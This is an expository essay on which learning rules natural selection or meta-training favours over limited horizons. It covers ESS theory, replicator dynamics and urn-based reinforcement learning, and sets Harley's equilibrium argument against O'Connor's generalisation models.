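# Short-term reward and long-run equilibrium in the training of learning agents

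## Learning rules, payoffs and the time a learner has

A learning rule is a procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes in its behaviour. Animals and computer programs that improve with practice both have learning rules. Some rules give decent results within a few tries at a new problem but never reach the best behaviour. Others do badly at first, sometimes for a long while, but end up doing better. A slower process, such as natural selection in animals, imitation among people or the training of a neural network, usually determines which rules exist. Researchers disagree about whether that process favours the quick rule or the slow one, but the answer depends a good deal on how long each learner has before the problem changes.

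### Rules, strategies and two loops

A strategy specifies what an agent does in every situation it can meet in a game or task. The learning rule produces the strategy and keeps revising it, so two agents with the same rule can end up with very different strategies.

Baldwin and Meese put pairs of pigs in a Skinner box, a cage where pressing a lever releases food, with the lever at one end and the food dispenser at the other. In the pairs that settled into a stable pattern, the dominant pig pressed the lever and then rushed over to the food, while the subordinate pig waited at the dispenser. Maynard Smith (1982), in the chapter *Learning the ESS*, explains that the pattern holds as long as each press releases enough food that some remains when the dominant pig arrives. Both pigs then get food, the dominant one after pressing and the subordinate one after waiting. Their strategies differ, but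 they plausibly share the same learning rule, roughly "do more of whatever has been followed by food".

The pigs already had that rule when they entered the box. Over many generations, natural selection had shaped how pigs learn, whereas each pig learned about levers within its own life. Machine-learning researchers call learning within one life or task the inner loop. The outer loop is the slower process that selects or adjusts how that learning works.

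*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case in which an agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to reach a goal somewhere on the rim, without knowing where. In the outer loop, the agent trains on many such tasks, each with the goal in a different place, and the training adjusts the parameters that govern how it adapts. In the inner loop, it has a handful of attempts to find one new goal, whereas a standard algorithm starting from scratch might need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn a single goal. But the outer loop uses far more data than ordinary training, and the resulting learner may do poorly on tasks unlike those it trained on.

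### Games, equilibrium and what spreads

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player that depends on what all of them do. The payoff can be food, money, offspring or a score. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. The pigs' arrangement is one, because a dominant pig that stopped pressing would get no food, and a subordinate pig that left the dispenser would lose its place at the food and gain nothing. With only one player, an equilibrium is the best available strategy, but with several players it can be bad for everyone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of the two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is an equilibrium even though both would do better if both cooperated.

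Biologists wanted something stricter, a strategy that a population would keep once it had it. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that, once common, no rare alternative can invade. Huttegger and Zollman (2010), in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, set out the standard definition. Call the common strategy r, for resident, and a rare alternative m, for mutant. Write u(m, r) for the payoff to m when it meets r, and likewise for the other pairings. Then r is an ESS if two conditions hold for every possible m:

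1. u(m, r) is no greater than u(r, r)
2. whenever those two payoffs are equal, u(r, m) is greater than u(m, m)

While a mutant strategy is rare, nearly everyone it meets plays r, so the first condition is that the mutant must not do better against r than r does against itself. This makes r a Nash equilibrium. If the mutant does exactly as well, the rare meetings with mutants decide which strategy does better overall, and the second condition requires r to do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. Skyrms points out in *Signals* that in Hawk–Dove, where Hawks fight over a resource and Doves give way, neither a population of Hawks nor a population of Doves is stable, because a few Doves do better than the residents among Hawks, as do a few Hawks among Doves.

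The ESS conditions describe a resting place and leave out the route to it. The usual model of the route is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, derived from simple population growth. If the users of strategy i multiply at a rate fᵢ, their share of the population xᵢ changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄),

where f̄ is the average of the growth rates across the population. Types that earn more than the average spread, and types that earn less shrink. Taylor and Jonker allow for two mechanisms. Successful individuals may leave more offspring who behave like them, or individuals may switch to whatever is doing well, which is why people use the same equation for genetic evolution and for imitation.

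Under a mild technical condition, a population close to an ESS moves back to it. However, Taylor and Jonker found a stable resting point of the equation that is not an ESS, and when generations are discrete, a population can overshoot an ESS and fail to settle there. Huttegger and Zollman argue that someone who only lists a game's ESSs will often miss states that matter to its evolution.

The types in the equation can be learning rules as well as strategies. If they are learning rules, fᵢ is the payoff that agents using rule i earn.

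### Balls in an urn

Much of the game-theoretic work uses a simple learning rule called Herrnstein reinforcement learning, which makes each act more likely in a state in proportion to the payoff the act has earned there. O'Connor, in *Evolving to Generalize*, describes it with urns. The agent has one urn for each state of the world, and each urn starts with one ball for each possible act, each a different colour. When a state comes up, the agent draws a ball from that state's urn and performs the matching act. It then returns the ball and adds more balls of the same colour, equal in number to the payoff.

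Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, write the same process in formulas. Let qᵢ(t) be the weight on act i at time t, which is the number of balls of that colour. Every weight starts at 1. If the agent takes act i and receives π(t), then qᵢ(t + 1) = qᵢ(t) + π(t), and the other weights don't change. The probability of choosing act i is qᵢ(t) / Σⱼ qⱼ(t). The rule is named after the psychologist Richard Herrnstein, whose matching law holds that individuals choose acts in proportion to the payoffs those acts have brought them.

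Learning slows as the urn fills. If the urn holds one red and one blue ball, a red draw that pays 2 adds two red balls and raises the chance of red from 50% to 75%. If it holds 50 balls of each colour, the same payoff raises the chance only to about 51%. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, count this in the rule's favour, because psychologists regularly find that human and animal learning is fast at first and then slows.

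Each urn also fills separately, so an agent that faces hundreds of states has to learn about each one from scratch, even if the states are similar. Generalised reinforcement learning (GRL) changes only this feature, by also adding balls to the urns of neighbouring states after each success.

### How networks learn

A neural network learns mainly by gradient descent. Training measures the network's error on some data and then shifts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. It repeats this many times.

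Meta-training trains an agent on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones, as in the circle example. Both loops can use gradient descent. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a well-known method in which the inner loop is ordinary gradient-based learning and the outer loop computes a further gradient to make that learning more effective.

The inner loop can also run with the weights frozen, as it does during in-context learning (ICL), when a trained network uses examples in its input to handle a new case. Dherin, Munn and colleagues note in *Learning without training* (2025) that large language models can do this even with patterns absent from their training. Researchers contrast ICL with in-weights learning (IWL), where the network answers from associations stored in its weights during training.

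In-context learning (ICL) does not require a separate meta-training scheme. Language models train by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment in a text and then receiving the right answer. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) points out that this already has the form meta-learning requires, prediction with feedback on errors, and that internet text may be varied enough to serve as the tasks. On that reading, ordinary training is an outer loop that produces ICL as its inner loop.

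### Three ways to score a rule

Let πₜ be the payoff in round t. The horizon T is the number of rounds that count before the problem changes or the run ends. The average payoff over the horizon is

(1/T) × (π₁ + π₂ + … + π_T).

That average is one way to score a learning rule. Another is the payoff at the end of the horizon, π_T, which excludes what the agent earned or lost in earlier rounds. A third is the limiting payoff, which the rule approaches if the rounds go on forever.

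Short-term and long-run payoffs are easy to confuse, and they can rank learning rules differently. Suppose rule A earns 0.8 in every round, while rule B earns 0 for 100 rounds and 1 in every round after that.

| Horizon T | A, last round | B, last round | A, average | B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

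B earns nothing for the first 100 rounds and then 0.2 more per round than A, so its average payoff doesn't catch up with A's until round 500. For any horizon from round 101 to round 499, B has the higher last-round payoff but A has the higher average. B wins in the limit, whether it needs a hundred rounds to start earning or a hundred million.

More generally, suppose the quick rule earns a per round from the start, while the slow rule earns nothing for d rounds and then b per round, with b greater than a. Their average payoffs are equal after T = d × b / (b − a) rounds, so the gap b − a matters as much as the delay. If A earned 0.99 per round instead of 0.8, B would need 10,000 rounds to catch up.

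Kaelbling, Littman and Moore make a similar point about machine learners in *Reinforcement Learning*. They call a guarantee of eventual optimal behaviour reassuring but useless in practice, and say that an agent which quickly levels off at 99% of the optimum may be preferable to one that is certain to reach the optimum but learns slowly at first. They prefer to measure regret, the reward a learner loses by having to learn instead of behaving optimally from the beginning. In the example, A's regret grows by 0.2 a round indefinitely, while B's stops growing at 100. Researchers call a learner "no-regret" if its regret becomes negligible relative to T as T grows, as in *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025). By this definition only B is no-regret, yet at round 300 its regret is 100 and A's is 60.

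The right score depends on whether early mistakes matter. Beck and colleagues include this choice in the meta-training objective, which sums the rewards from attempt K to the end of the learner's time on a task. When K is zero, every reward counts. A larger K doesn't count rewards from the first attempts, so the agent can use them to explore, and training produces learners that take more risks early on.

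The limit is the hardest score to defend as a description of what learners do. Roth and Erev compared several variants of the urn rule with experiments in which people played a bargaining game ten times. The variants end up in different places, but in this game the differences appeared only in the very long term, in simulations of up to a million rounds. While the learning curve was just beginning to flatten, the variants' predictions were similar to each other and to the human data. Long-run results can therefore be correct and still may be a poor guide to what a learner does in ten rounds, or even ten thousand.

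The score also changes what the replicator equation predicts. Suppose a population is initially half A and half B, and everyone starts learning afresh whenever the problem changes. If growth depends on average payoff, A takes over when the problem changes every 300 rounds, and B takes over when it changes every 1,000. If growth depends only on the payoff in the final round before each change, B takes over in both cases.

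### The question and three answers to it

When an outer loop rewards learners over a limited horizon, which learning rules does it favour, and do those rules lead to equilibrium or leave behaviour permanently short of it? The evolutionary and game-theoretic literature offers three main views.

- Maynard Smith and the biologist C. B. Harley hold that selection favours rules which lead agents to an ESS, because a rule that gets there ends up earning more than one that does not.
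- O'Connor holds that where problems change often, selection can favour rules which generalise quickly, even though they never reach the ESS.
- McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, hold that the answer depends on the other learners, and that when learning rules change slowly enough compared with strategies, a rule that also weighs the other player's payoff can displace one that pursues only its own.

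## The view that selection favours rules which reach equilibrium

Harley argued in *Learning the Evolutionarily Stable Strategy* (1981) that selection favours learning rules that reach equilibrium, and Maynard Smith adopted the argument in a 1982 book and a 1984 article. Both conclude that the learning rules that exist today should be ones that learn evolutionarily stable strategies (ESSs).

In *Learning the ESS*, Maynard Smith borrows Richard Dawkins's term "developmentally stable strategy" for behaviour that learning keeps in place, as genetic inheritance does an ESS, and gives the two pigs as an example. If Harley is right, a biologist can predict how animals will behave in a game by working out its ESS, without asking whether they learn the behaviour or are born with it. O'Connor notes that theorists have used Harley's argument to support the claim that we should see ESS behaviour in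 the real world.

### The argument step by step

The reasoning needs five premises:

1. Agents inherit learning rules, and rules whose users earn more become more common.
2. The resident rule, R, does not lead its users to an ESS in some game that they play.
3. A mutant rule, M, which does lead to an ESS, can arise.
4. What agents earn while they are still learning makes no difference. Only their payoffs once behaviour has settled count.
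5. Once behaviour has settled, users of M earn more than users of R.

It follows that M can invade, so R was never stable.

In one Hawk–Dove game, a Hawk earns 1 against a Hawk and 4 against a Dove, while a Dove earns 2 against a Hawk and 3 against a Dove. The ESS is a mixed strategy, which picks acts at random with fixed probabilities, and in this game it plays Hawk half the time. If the resident rule leaves everyone playing Hawk 80% of the time, Hawk earns 1.6 on average and Dove 2.2, so the residents earn 1.72. A rare mutant that had learned to play Hawk half the time would earn 1.9, so its rule would spread.

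Much of the argument's appeal comes from its generality. It applies however the two rules work, even if R falls short in only one game that matters.

The premise that early payoffs make no difference deserves the most scrutiny. O'Connor points out that Harley and Maynard Smith explicitly depend on it, and that most later game-theoretic work on the evolution of learning shares it. It is a reasonable simplification for an animal that plays the same game for a long time. If a slow rule needs 10,000 rounds to catch up with its rival, the slow start hardly affects the total payoff over a life of a million rounds. The assumption also makes analysis easier. Dridi and Lehmann (2014) remark in *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules* that even trial-and-error learning is very hard to analyse mathematically without simplifying and looking only at where it ends up.

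### Harley's relative payoff sum rule

Harley also proposed a specific learning rule, the relative payoff sum. Perepelitsa (2019), in *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations*, sets it out as follows. As with the urn rule, the agent keeps a running total Sᵢ for each act i and chooses acts in proportion to their totals. After each round, every total changes to

Sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − μ) Sᵢ(t) + μ rᵢ + Pᵢ(t).

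Pᵢ(t) is the payoff if the agent took act i in that round, and zero if it didn't. Payoffs can't be negative. The memory factor μ is the fraction of each total that fades every round, so old payoffs gradually lose their influence. The residual rᵢ is the level a total returns to if the act earns nothing, and it might represent an inborn preference for the act. If μ is zero, nothing fades and the residuals drop out of the formula, which leaves the urn rule.

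Suppose act A always pays 2 and act B always pays 1. Both residuals are 1, both totals start at 1, and μ is 0.1. One possible run goes like this:

| Round | Chance of A | Act taken | Payoff | Total for A afterwards | Total for B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 75% | B | 1 | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 58% | A | 2 | 4.62 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 71% | A | 2 | 6.26 | 1.81 |

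In round 2 the agent took the worse act, and its chance of taking A, the better one, fell from 75% to 58%. In round 5 that chance is 78%. Any positive payoff strengthens the act that earned it, and the agent never compares that payoff with what the other act would have earned. A becomes more likely only because its payoffs are larger and, as a result, come more and more often.

On average, a total stops changing when the amount that fades each round equals the amount added, which happens when Sᵢ = rᵢ + pᵢuᵢ/μ, where pᵢ is the chance of taking act i and uᵢ is its payoff. With these numbers, the agent ends up choosing A about 91% of the time. Cutting both residuals to 0.1 raises that to 99%. Raising μ to 0.5 while keeping the residuals at 1 lowers it to roughly 70%, because payoffs from A now fade too quickly to build up a large total.

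So Harley's own rule can fail to reach the ESS. Perepelitsa finds the same failure in large populations of such learners who meet at random in games with two acts. With fading memory and positive residuals, they all settle on a mixed strategy, even if the game's only equilibrium is for everyone to choose A. With residuals of zero, they learn to choose A, and they learn faster than agents with perfect memory. Larger memory factors appear to speed up learning further. Perepelitsa concludes that natural selection should favour small residuals and large memory factors, which produce agents that act mainly on their last few payoffs.

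That conclusion assumes the game stays the same. An agent with no residuals soon almost stops trying B, so if B later became the better act, the agent would be slow to discover it. Residuals slightly lower the agent's expected payoff in every round of an unchanging game, but they keep the agent trying B.

### What the urn rule reaches in the long run

The urn rule has no such leftover experimentation. Laslier, Topol and Walliser (2001), in *A behavioral learning process in games*, study it under the name cumulative proportional reinforcement. They prove that when a single agent chooses among acts with uncertain payoffs, and the odds never change, its behaviour converges with probability 1 to the act with the highest expected payoff, or to the set of best acts if several tie.

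A rough calculation shows why. If the urn holds Q balls, the chance of drawing a colour is its share of them, so the number of balls for an act with reward u grows by an average proportion of u/Q per round. Both colours grow, but the better act's colour always grows proportionally faster, so its share rises towards 1. This is the replicator equation again, with acts in place of types and an extra factor of 1/Q that slows the change as the urn fills.

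The slowing is severe. If A yields 2 and B yields 1, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, then ignoring luck the chance of choosing B after t rounds is about 1/√(2t + 4). That is 7% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 10,000, so cutting the rate of mistakes by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds. If B yields 1.8, the agent still chooses it 38% of the time after 100 rounds and 28% of the time after 10,000. The theorem covers both cases. When B yields 1.8, though, the mistakes reduce the agent's expected payoff by only about 3% by round 10,000.

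With two players, Laslier and colleagues find that the rule converges with positive probability to any strict pure Nash equilibrium, in which each player has a definite act and would lose by changing it. It converges with zero probability to some mixed equilibria. This supports Harley's view in games where the players have distinct roles, such as owner and intruder, because the ESSs of those games are exactly the strict Nash equilibria, a result of Selten's that Huttegger and Zollman report. But when a game has several ESSs, the one a pair reaches depends partly on chance.

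In *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, Beggs adds that when all players use the rule, they eventually abandon dominated strategies, those that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. They also abandon strategies that become dominated once those are gone. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, average payoffs converge to what perfect play would yield. Together, the results indicate that a very simple learner often reaches equilibrium eventually, but Harley must also show that such a learner would displace its rivals.

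### Does the better learner take over?

In 1984 Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein published a commentary whose title begins "Gaps in Harley's argument". The Hawk–Dove example shows one difficulty with the argument, which is that a rule can earn more than the residents without being the rule that replaces them. The mutant that learned the ESS earned 1.9 among residents who played Hawk too often, but a mutant that always played Dove would have earned 2.2, even though always playing Dove is not an ESS.

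As the Doves multiply, Hawks become rarer and Dove loses its advantage, until half of all plays are Hawk. At that point everyone earns 2.5 whatever they do. The mix is the same in a population where half the members are Hawks for life and half are Doves for life, and a learner would do no better there than anyone else. Harley's argument therefore predicts the frequencies of the acts but doesn't show that anyone learns them.

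Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, question whether better choosers always drive out worse ones. They add a fourth strategy to rock–scissors–paper that is never the best reply to any population. If agents inherit fixed acts, the population swings between rock, scissors and paper in widening cycles. The best act at any given moment is also rare then, so the fourth strategy can beat the average without ever being best, and it survives. This result depends on discrete generations. In a second example, some agents instead inherit a simple learning rule of choosing the best reply to the previous period's population. These learners still fail to eliminate the agents with the inferior strategy, even when the periods are shortened.

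A defender of Harley can argue that replying to the last period is a poor way to learn, since the population has moved on by the time the reply comes. Dekel and Scotchmer also prove, in Harley's favour, that a strategy which is never a best reply dies out if agents can inherit mixed strategies. I think the invasion step holds in many games but needs checking against the particular rules and game, which is a narrower lesson than the title of the commentary suggests.

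In *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2021), Schipper later challenged the same step with an impossibility result that focuses on the opponent, who may gain by teaching a learner bad habits.

### Would a population of learners play the ESS?

Hines and Bishop (1983), in *On learning and the evolutionarily stable strategy*, note that ESS models usually assume offspring acquire their parents' strategy exactly, whether through genes or by instruction. They show analytically that if transmission is inexact, learning can increase the variety of strategies in a population, and the population's average strategy can differ appreciably from an ESS.

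One possible reply is that selection should then favour more accurate learners, which would shrink the error. Another is that Harley had in mind animals that learn from their own payoffs, which doesn't require accurate copying. Perepelitsa's results partly support the second reply. In a game like Hawk–Dove, learners with perfect memory bring the population's average to the ESS frequency, but most of them may never play the ESS mixture themselves. They generally go on playing different strategies because, once the average reaches equilibrium, both acts yield the same payoff and the learners have nothing further to learn.

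Alasdair Houston commented on Harley's paper in 1983 and returned to the subject with Brian Sumida in *Learning Rules, Matching and Frequency Dependence* (1987). Harley's rule produces matching almost by construction, because with residuals of zero, an agent's chance of taking an act equals that act's share of the payoffs it remembers. Whether matching is a good way to behave depends on why payoffs change.

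Suppose an animal feeds at two patches. Patch B always yields 1 unit of food per visit. Patch A yields 2 − 2p, where p is the fraction of the animal's visits that go to A, because the food there needs time to grow back. An animal that follows the matching rule adjusts its visits until both patches yield the same per visit, which happens at p = 0.5, and it averages 1. If it visited A only a quarter of the time, A would yield 1.5 and the overall average would be 1.125. Now let p be the fraction of a large population that goes to A, so that payoffs are frequency-dependent. One animal's choice barely changes p, so at p = 0.5 no animal can gain by switching patches. Matching therefore reaches equilibrium in the population, even though it leaves an animal feeding alone with less food than it could get.

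Harley's subject was games against others, so his defenders can accept the second half of that example as a limit on his claim. But an animal probably uses much the same learning rule for both kinds of problem, and selection would act on its total payoff from the two.

### Why learn at all?

Rory Smead, as O'Connor reports, grants that the surviving rules lead to an ESS but questions what learning adds. An agent born playing the ESS does as well as one that learns to play it. If learning takes any extra time or brain tissue, the born player does better and can invade. Maynard Smith was aware of the problem. Combined with Harley's argument, the objection implies that no learning rule would be stable, because rules that miss the ESS lose to rules that reach it, and those lose to agents that don't learn.

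Biologists usually reply that learning is an advantage when the environment changes, because a learner can adapt, while an agent born with the right behaviour for one situation is stuck with it in the next. Dridi and Lehmann cite a long line of work for the view that selection favours learning only if the environment varies within or between generations. This answers Smead, but it makes Harley's neglect of early payoffs much harder to defend, since the learner has to start again after every change.

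Suppose two situations are equally common, and in each the right act yields a payoff of 1 and the wrong act yields 0. An agent born with one fixed act averages 0.5. The slow rule from the earlier comparison of payoffs gets 0 for the first 100 rounds after each change and 1 a round from then on. If learning reduces the payoff by 0.1 in every round, the slow learner beats the fixed agent when changes come more than 250 rounds apart. At 300 rounds apart, the slow learner averages about 0.57, so learning is worthwhile. But the quick rule, which gets a steady 0.8 before the same deduction, would average 0.7 and displace the slow rule. O'Connor's model, in which generalising learners can win despite never reaching the ESS, develops this possibility.

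Harley's premise still holds in one kind of changing world, where conditions differ unpredictably between generations but stay constant within a lifetime. A long-lived animal then learns once, early on, and uses the result for the rest of its life, so the payoffs from the learning period are a small part of the total. A fixed strategy does badly because the best one for the next generation can't be predicted. Harley's argument is strongest in this case and weakens as changes within a lifetime become more frequent.

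Zollman and Smead (2010) are among the few who dropped the premise before O'Connor did. By her account, they calculated agents' fitness in an evolutionary model from the interim strategies their learning rules had developed, instead of the strategies they would eventually settle on. A rule therefore gains no fitness from an equilibrium its users haven't yet reached.

Huttegger and Zollman make a broader criticism of what they call ESS methodology, in which biologists describe a situation as a game, find its ESSs, and treat those as the possible outcomes of evolution. They accept the ESS as a concept, but the methodology leaves out how a population reaches equilibrium. Their example is the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a needy or healthy individual can send a costly signal and a relative then decides whether to give up a resource. Research has focused mostly on the ESS in which only the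 needy signal and only signallers receive help. Huttegger and Zollman argue that games like this one also have states that are stable under the replicator equation without being ESSs, and that such states are widespread. Harley's argument has a similar weakness, because it compares learning rules only after their users have reached equilibrium.

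## The view that selection favours rules which generalise quickly

Animals routinely apply what they have learned about one thing to similar things. In 1920 the psychologists Watson and Rayner frightened an infant with a loud noise whenever he touched a white rat, and he later showed fear of a rabbit and a fur coat as well. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reports evidence of such generalisation in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals.

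O'Connor points out that this is hard to reconcile with Harley's argument. In her models, learners that generalise don't reach the ESS, so by Harley's reasoning selection should have favoured learners that do. Her explanation is that generalising speeds up learning, which matters when problems change often.

### The approximation game

O'Connor's model has a single player and a row of states, numbered from 1 to N. In each round, the agent observes a randomly chosen state and chooses an act, also numbered from 1 to N. In state 40, for example, act 40 is ideal, act 41 is nearly as good, and act 90 is useless. This is strictly a decision problem, since there is no opponent, but it has the same form as a one-player game. The only ESS is to take the ideal act in every state.

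The payoff follows a bell curve, 2 × exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance between the state and the act and w is the width of the curve. With w = 10, the payoff is 2 for a perfect match, 1.21 for an act 10 places off, and 0.02 for an act 30 places off.

GRL adds a second bell curve, which sets how far the reinforcement from each success spreads to other states. The urn for a state k places away gets exp(−k²/2v²) times as many balls as the current state's urn, where v is the reinforcement width. As v approaches zero, GRL becomes Herrnstein reinforcement learning.

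Suppose both widths are 10, there are 100 states, and the agent takes act 43 in state 40. It earns 1.91 and adds 1.91 balls for act 43 to the urn for state 40, and 1.16 to the urn for state 50, a state it may never have met. If it later takes act 43 in state 50, it will earn 1.57, whereas a random act would earn about 0.5 there. But the added balls also make it less likely to take act 50 in that state, which would earn 2.

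O'Connor interprets the states as perceptions, such as how a berry looks or smells to a bird. She therefore assumes in the model that things which seem alike call for similar responses. She argues elsewhere that perceived similarity tends to evolve so that this is true, but accepts that her account of generalisation is incomplete without a fuller explanation of how this happens.

### The ceiling on accuracy

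A Herrnstein learner eventually takes the ideal act in every state, because the convergence result for the urn rule applies to each urn separately. Under GRL, every success in state 40 also adds balls for act 40 to the urn for state 41, where act 41 would be better, so the learner can't reach the ideal act in every state.

O'Connor demonstrates the problem with two equally common states and two acts. The right act earns a reward of 2 and the wrong act earns a reward of 1. Each reward adds that many balls to the current state's urn and α times as many to the other urn, where the spillover α is between 0 and 1.

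Let p be the chance of the right act once behaviour has settled. By symmetry it is the same in both states. Over two rounds, one in each state, the urn for state 1 gains on average

- 2p + α(1 − p) balls for its right act, where the second term comes from mistakes in state 2
- (1 − p) + 2αp balls for its wrong act, where the second term comes from correct choices in state 2.

The two lines add up to (1 + α)(1 + p). Behaviour is settled when the right act's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones, so

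p = [2p + α(1 − p)] / [(1 + α)(1 + p)],

which rearranges to

(1 + α)p² + (2α − 1)p − α = 0.

O'Connor measures success as the expected payoff divided by the best possible payoff, which comes to (1 + p)/2 in this game.

| Spillover α | Chance of the right act, p | Success, (1 + p)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.836 | 0.918 |
| 0.3 | 0.658 | 0.829 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

For α = 0.1, O'Connor gives a chance of 5/6, or 0.833. The equation gives 0.836, so her figure is probably rounded. The difference in success is about 0.001 and doesn't affect her argument.

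With α = 0.1, about 9% of the new balls in each urn would be for the wrong act even if the agent made no mistakes. Those balls cause mistakes, and each mistake adds more balls for the wrong act because it still earns a reward of 1. The error rate eventually settles at 16%. When α is very small, the error rate is about twice α. When α is 1, the two urns always have the same contents, so any act the agent prefers is right in one state and wrong in the other, and the agent does no better than chance.

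O'Connor's simulations of the two-state game are consistent with this. Success rose to a limit and stayed there, and the limit was lower for higher values of α. She argues that larger approximation games also have a limit, because any two neighbouring states interfere with each other in the same way. Generalising is harmless only if an act is ideal in all the states it spreads to.

### Why generalising is faster

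A simplified estimation problem shows what a learner gains by sharing experience between states. Suppose the learner must estimate one quantity for each of N states from T samples, spread evenly across the states, with noise of variance σ². If it keeps the states separate, it has T/N samples for each estimate, and the expected squared error of each is Nσ²/T.

The learner could instead pool all the samples into one average and use that for every state. Noise then contributes an error of only σ²/T. But the states differ, so the average is wrong for most of them, which adds a squared bias, b², that no amount of data removes. The total error is b² + σ²/T, which equals the error of separate estimates when

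T = (N − 1)σ²/b².

With 100 states, σ² = 1 and b² = 0.1, this comes to 990 samples, or about ten for each state. Pooling is better only before that point. More states or noisier samples move the crossing point later, while larger differences between states move it earlier.

GRL lies between these extremes because it shares experience mainly among near neighbours. If the true values rise linearly along the 100 states, averaging within blocks of ten neighbours leaves a squared bias of only about 0.001.

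| Samples T | Error, all states pooled | Error, blocks of ten | Error, separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.101 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.011 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |

Blocks of ten do best from about 91 samples to about 91,000, so moderate generalisation can remain the best choice long after full pooling has begun to do worse.

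Payoffs in the approximation game aren't noisy, but the agent still has too little experience because it can't try most combinations of state and act. With 100 states and 100 acts there are 10,000 combinations, and an agent that keeps its urns separate can try at most a tenth of them in 1,000 rounds. With 500 of each, there are 250,000 combinations.

### What the simulations found

O'Connor simulated games with 100 to 500 states, in runs of 1,000 to 1 million rounds. She compared Herrnstein reinforcement learning with GRL at reinforcement widths of 5, 10, 15 and 20, tried payoff widths from 1 to 20, and averaged the results of 50 runs for each combination.

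With a payoff width of 10, each of the five rules did best under some conditions. The widest generaliser did best in short runs with many states, where an agent has to improve quickly from a very low base. Choosing at random succeeds about 23% of the time with 100 states but only 5% with 500. Herrnstein learners did best in the longest runs and in games with fewer states. O'Connor found much the same pattern with two other versions of the rules. In one, a success in one state also removes balls for that act from other states' urns. In the other, old experience counts for less than new.

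In the evolutionary model, she assumes that a population faces a new game with 100 states every 1,000 rounds. Under the replicator equation, GRL with a width of 10 displaces the other four rules. This follows from the simulations, because a player's payoff in a one-player game doesn't depend on what others do, so the rule with the highest payoff always takes over.

O'Connor gives each rule a last-round score, which is the expected payoff of the strategy it has developed by the end of a run. This is slightly odd, since she criticises Harley for disregarding payoffs during learning, but it makes her test harder for generalisers to pass. Scoring by average payoff would lengthen the horizons over which generalising wins, because a slow rule takes longer to catch up on that measure. It might also favour a width greater than 10 in the game with 100 states.

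### Conditions for the result

Generalising helps only if nearly correct acts are also rewarded. With a payoff width of 1, an act three places away from the correct one earns 0.02 instead of 2, so an agent gains almost nothing by repeating in one state what worked in another. O'Connor found that generalisation gives no advantage when the payoff curve is very narrow. Her argument applies much better to problems like foraging than to problems like opening a combination lock, where a nearly correct combination earns nothing.

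Many natural problems favour generalisers more than O'Connor's simulations do. A bird learning about blackberries may face hundreds of combinations of size, colour and smell, but it has only two acts, to eat or not to eat. Nearly all neighbouring states have the same best act, so generalising causes errors only near the boundary between edible and inedible berries. O'Connor concludes that GRL should outperform Herrnstein learning for longer in such cases.

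In her main model, agents also start each new game with fresh urns, whereas real animals carry over old habits. She reports that generalisation still evolved under a wide range of settings when agents had to unlearn the previous game, but she gives no figures because, she says, the models take long to describe and the results are unsurprising. Her claim is plausible, because a wide reinforcement curve puts more balls in the urns during the old game but also adds more during the new one, so old habits need not be harder to displace. Still, animals normally have to unlearn, so the figures would have been worth printing.

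The winning rule, GRL with a width of 10, beats four particular rivals, but O'Connor concedes that any other rule that did better within 1,000 rounds could invade. She says she aims to show that selection favours speed, not one specific rule. She thinks Harley and Maynard Smith are right that there is selection for reaching an ESS, but wrong to treat it as the only or most important kind. Her point about speed is fair, but it leaves open whether an invading rule could be both quick and accurate. If it could, selection for speed wouldn't leave behaviour permanently short of equilibrium.

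### Generalising first and discriminating later

O'Connor describes such a rule in a footnote. Animals learn to discriminate between similar situations when doing so benefits them, and a learner could start by generalising and become more precise later.

Shepard (1987) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. He treats generalisation as a reasonable guess from little evidence. An animal that finds one berry edible doesn't know how wide the range of edible berries is. If the range is 10 units wide and could lie anywhere around the first berry, a berry 2 units away has an 80% chance of being edible, and a berry 5 units away has a 50% chance. Averaged over all the widths the range might have, the chance falls steeply with distance at first and then levels off. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, add that as the animal discovers which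 other stimuli have the same consequence, its responses should move towards the true probabilities. Such a learner loses no accuracy in the long run, because it generalises only as far as its evidence warrants.

Sherstov and Stone (2005), in *Function Approximation via Tile Coding*, tested something similar on a program that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. At each step the program chose a direction and a setting between 0 and 1, which affected its chance of moving as intended. It applied what it learned at one setting to nearby settings, and the experimenters compared three breadths for this generalisation. When falls carried a heavy penalty, the broadest helped during the first few hundred attempts, because the program learned from one fall to avoid a whole range of settings. After about 55,000 attempts the order had reversed, although the differences were only a few percentage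 points. A program that adjusted its breadth while learning did better than one with any fixed breadth.

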